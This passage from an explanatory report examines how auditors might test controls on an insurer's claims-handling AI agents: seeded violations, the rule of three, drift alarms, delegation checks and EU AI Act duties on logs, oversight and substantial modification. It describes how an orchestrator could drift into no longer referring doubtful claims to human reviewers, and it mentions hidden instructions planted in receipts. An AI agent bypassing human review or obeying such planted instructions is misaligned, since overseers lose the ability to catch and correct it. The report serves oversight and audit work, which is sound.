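Edited decisions test only the alarm. Testers should also delete the rule about undated receipts from the copy's context and let the orchestrator decide the claims itself, which tests both the alarm and whether the telemetry picks up the change.

Testers should keep timing each test until someone restricts the agent, because staff may not act on an alert, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

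### The rule of three

Even if the controls catch all 60 seeded violations, they might miss some in future. A rule from medical statistics gives a limit on how many. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

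The rule follows from a short calculation. If a control misses a share p of violations, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 60 trials produce no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Running 600 trials without a miss would lower that limit to about 0.5%, while a single miss in 60 would raise it to about 8%.

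These limits apply only to the kinds of violation that testers tried, in the proportions they tried them. If they divided the 60 trials equally among six kinds, each kind would get only ten, and its limit would be about 26%. Testers should vary the amounts, times and agents, because repeating an identical request adds almost no information. Even then, the trials would not measure how well the controls handle hidden instructions in receipts.

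The rule also applies to the auditor's sample. If all 60 sampled payments trace back to a grant, up to 5% of the rest, or nine payments a day, might not. The auditor should use the sample to check the software that matches every payment to a grant, not to replace that software.

A test copy can also differ from the live system. For instance, it might lack a direct connection to the bank that staff have forgotten about. Testers could therefore send a few harmless requests through the live gateway, such as a forbidden payment of €501 to one of the insurer's own accounts.

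If the gateway accepts even one forbidden delegation, the auditor should fail the insurer on chain integrity until it fixes the fault, because anyone who repeats the request will probably succeed. A missed drift trial needs more judgement, and the auditor should compare the delay with what the insurer would lose in that time.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

Most of the guidance on these controls is voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's status under the Act depends on its field, its actions and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that only writes software generally isn't.

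The insurer's agents are probably not high-risk. According to the German engineering association VDE, insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use high-risk systems for risk assessment and pricing in health and life insurance. Paying for a delayed suitcase falls outside those uses. But the boundary isn't completely clear, because Nannini and colleagues use a broader category, classifying customer service agents as high-risk if a company integrates them into "credit/insurance decisions". The insurer should record why it considers its agents exempt, and reconsider if it ever uses them to price health cover. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a vendor can't avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer alone if its other materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable.

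Other EU laws apply to the insurer either way. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required insurers to manage technology risks, report incidents and oversee technology suppliers. Data protection law covers the personal data in claims, including medical certificates.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. For systems already in use by the relevant date, the duties generally apply only after a significant design change.

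### Logs, oversight and monitoring

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that built a high-risk agent for itself would be both. The main duties appear in *Article 12* on logs (artificialintelligenceact.eu), *Article 26* on monitoring by deployers (European Commission), and *Article 72* on monitoring by providers (European Commission).

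| Subject | Duty for a high-risk system | What the articles leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | The provider builds in automatic logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications | Whether the logs must cover each delegation |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider makes oversight possible, and the deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do it | How many decisions a person should review |
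| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | The deployer follows the instructions for use, keeps logs for at least six months, and suspends a system that may present a risk | The longest acceptable detection delay |
| Monitoring by the provider (Article 72) | The provider analyses performance throughout the system's life, including interaction with other AI systems where relevant | Which measures and thresholds to use |

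The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Financial institutions can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so an insurer with a high-risk agent would have to look to those rules for details.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures begin in delegation or human oversight. This argument goes further than the text of Article 12, but an auditor needs records of delegation to trace a payment to the manager.

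Assigning a reviewer isn't enough either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that human oversight is meaningful only if the software that decides when to involve a person is well calibrated. The insurer's staff may carefully review every claim they receive and still never see the undated receipts that the orchestrator no longer refers to them.

### Drift as a substantial modification

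Under the Act, a substantial modification creates a legally "new" system, which needs a new conformity assessment to show that it meets the high-risk requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares this with EU machinery rules, under which an unplanned change counts as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

For AI, the change must occur after launch, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the first assessment. It must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Drift could meet this definition, but a fall in the referral rate alone does not.

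Suppose the insurer's orchestrator were high-risk and its referral rate fell from 10% to 4%:

| Cause | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The system keeps learning, within changes the provider set out in the first assessment | No |
| A summary dropped the rule about undated receipts, so people no longer review them | Possibly, because the change was unplanned and weakens human oversight |
| The supplier replaced the language model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it and whether compliance is affected |
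| Travellers sent in fewer doubtful claims | No, because the system hasn't changed |

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) attributes the exemption for planned learning to Article 43(4). *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to human oversight among those that can affect compliance, which supports the answer on the lost rule.

A provider has some influence over whether a change requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that providers choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that listed almost every change as foreseen would rarely need another assessment, so an auditor should ask whether the provider also tested those changes.

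The question is harder when one AI system relies on another's output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update to the first makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The second may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system has had a substantial modification on its own. At the insurer, an update to the document-reading agent could have a similar effect on the orchestrator, and auditing each agent separately might miss it.

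Nannini and colleagues argue that EU product law was written for discrete changes such as software updates, whereas an agent may change gradually as it accumulates memories. They recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and setting thresholds for reassessment. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market.

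That conclusion was premature. They published it in April 2026, before the EU postponed the duties. They also cite Rath's simulation as an empirical study of drift. But their reasoning will matter once the duties apply, because a provider that can't detect changes will struggle to show that its system still complies. In June 2026, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

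### US rules and ISO/IEC 42001

US state laws on frontier developers, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, target companies that train the most powerful models and cover few organisations that only deploy agents. Federal guidance for banks on managing model risk, issued on 17 April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*. The agencies that issued it plan to request information on the subject.

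ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It is voluntary, but an organisation can have an outside body certify that it complies. Help Net Security's opinion piece *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* applies the standard to agents by recommending that organisations register them, review them regularly, log their actions under a specific identity and retire them when no longer needed.

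A customer could require the certificate in a contract. The certificate would show that the insurer has a system for managing AI, but not that the drift alarm works, so the auditor should still ask for the seeded tests. It doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act either. European standards bodies are drafting separate standards for that.

### Should these controls be mandatory?

Cost is a serious objection for small deployers, who also collect data slowly. A travel agency whose agent handled 10 claims a day would need 54 days to collect the 540 claims that the insurer's alarm needs, and spending more on software would not shorten the wait. The EU has given smaller companies simpler documentation and lower penalties, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many of the substantive requirements remain.

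The best reply is to put more of the duty on the provider. If 20 such agencies used the same agent for similar claims, the provider could combine their results and detect the change in under three days. It could also run the seeded tests once for all of them. Each agency would still have to set its own payment limits and name a responsible person.

Combining results means sharing records, which strengthens the objection about surveillance. A log that traces each payment to a person also shows when the claims manager worked and how quickly reviewers made decisions, which an employer could use to rank staff. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't give them a veto. A mandatory rule should therefore restrict who may read the logs and for what purpose. The provider could receive daily counts of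 referrals without names or medical documents. But the manager's name has to remain in the grant, because without it nobody could trace a payment to her.

A mandatory rule could also produce paperwork instead of control. An insurer could have a monitoring plan, an accountability register and a chart of referrals, and still make its alarm so insensitive that it never went off. To counter this, regulators could ask for test results, such as the number of missed violations and the time taken to detect a seeded change. But companies that design their own tests have a reason to make them easy, so the auditor should choose at least some of the violations and keep them secret until the test.

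The strongest objection to detailed rules on drift is that the standards are immature. The EU cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Its new list of specialisms for assessment bodies mentions agentic AI under "emerging" technologies but doesn't explain how to test an agent. Nannini and colleagues report that there are hardly any validated methods for evaluating agents. A legal threshold set now, such as a maximum fall of two percentage points in referrals, would be arbitrary.

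This objection is much weaker for delegation. Software can already check whether a token has expired or a payment exceeds its limit, and an auditor can test both checks. A regulator could require them for agents that move money or take other actions that are hard to reverse. For drift, the regulator could require organisations to measure and disclose their detection delay, but let them set the threshold until there is better evidence.
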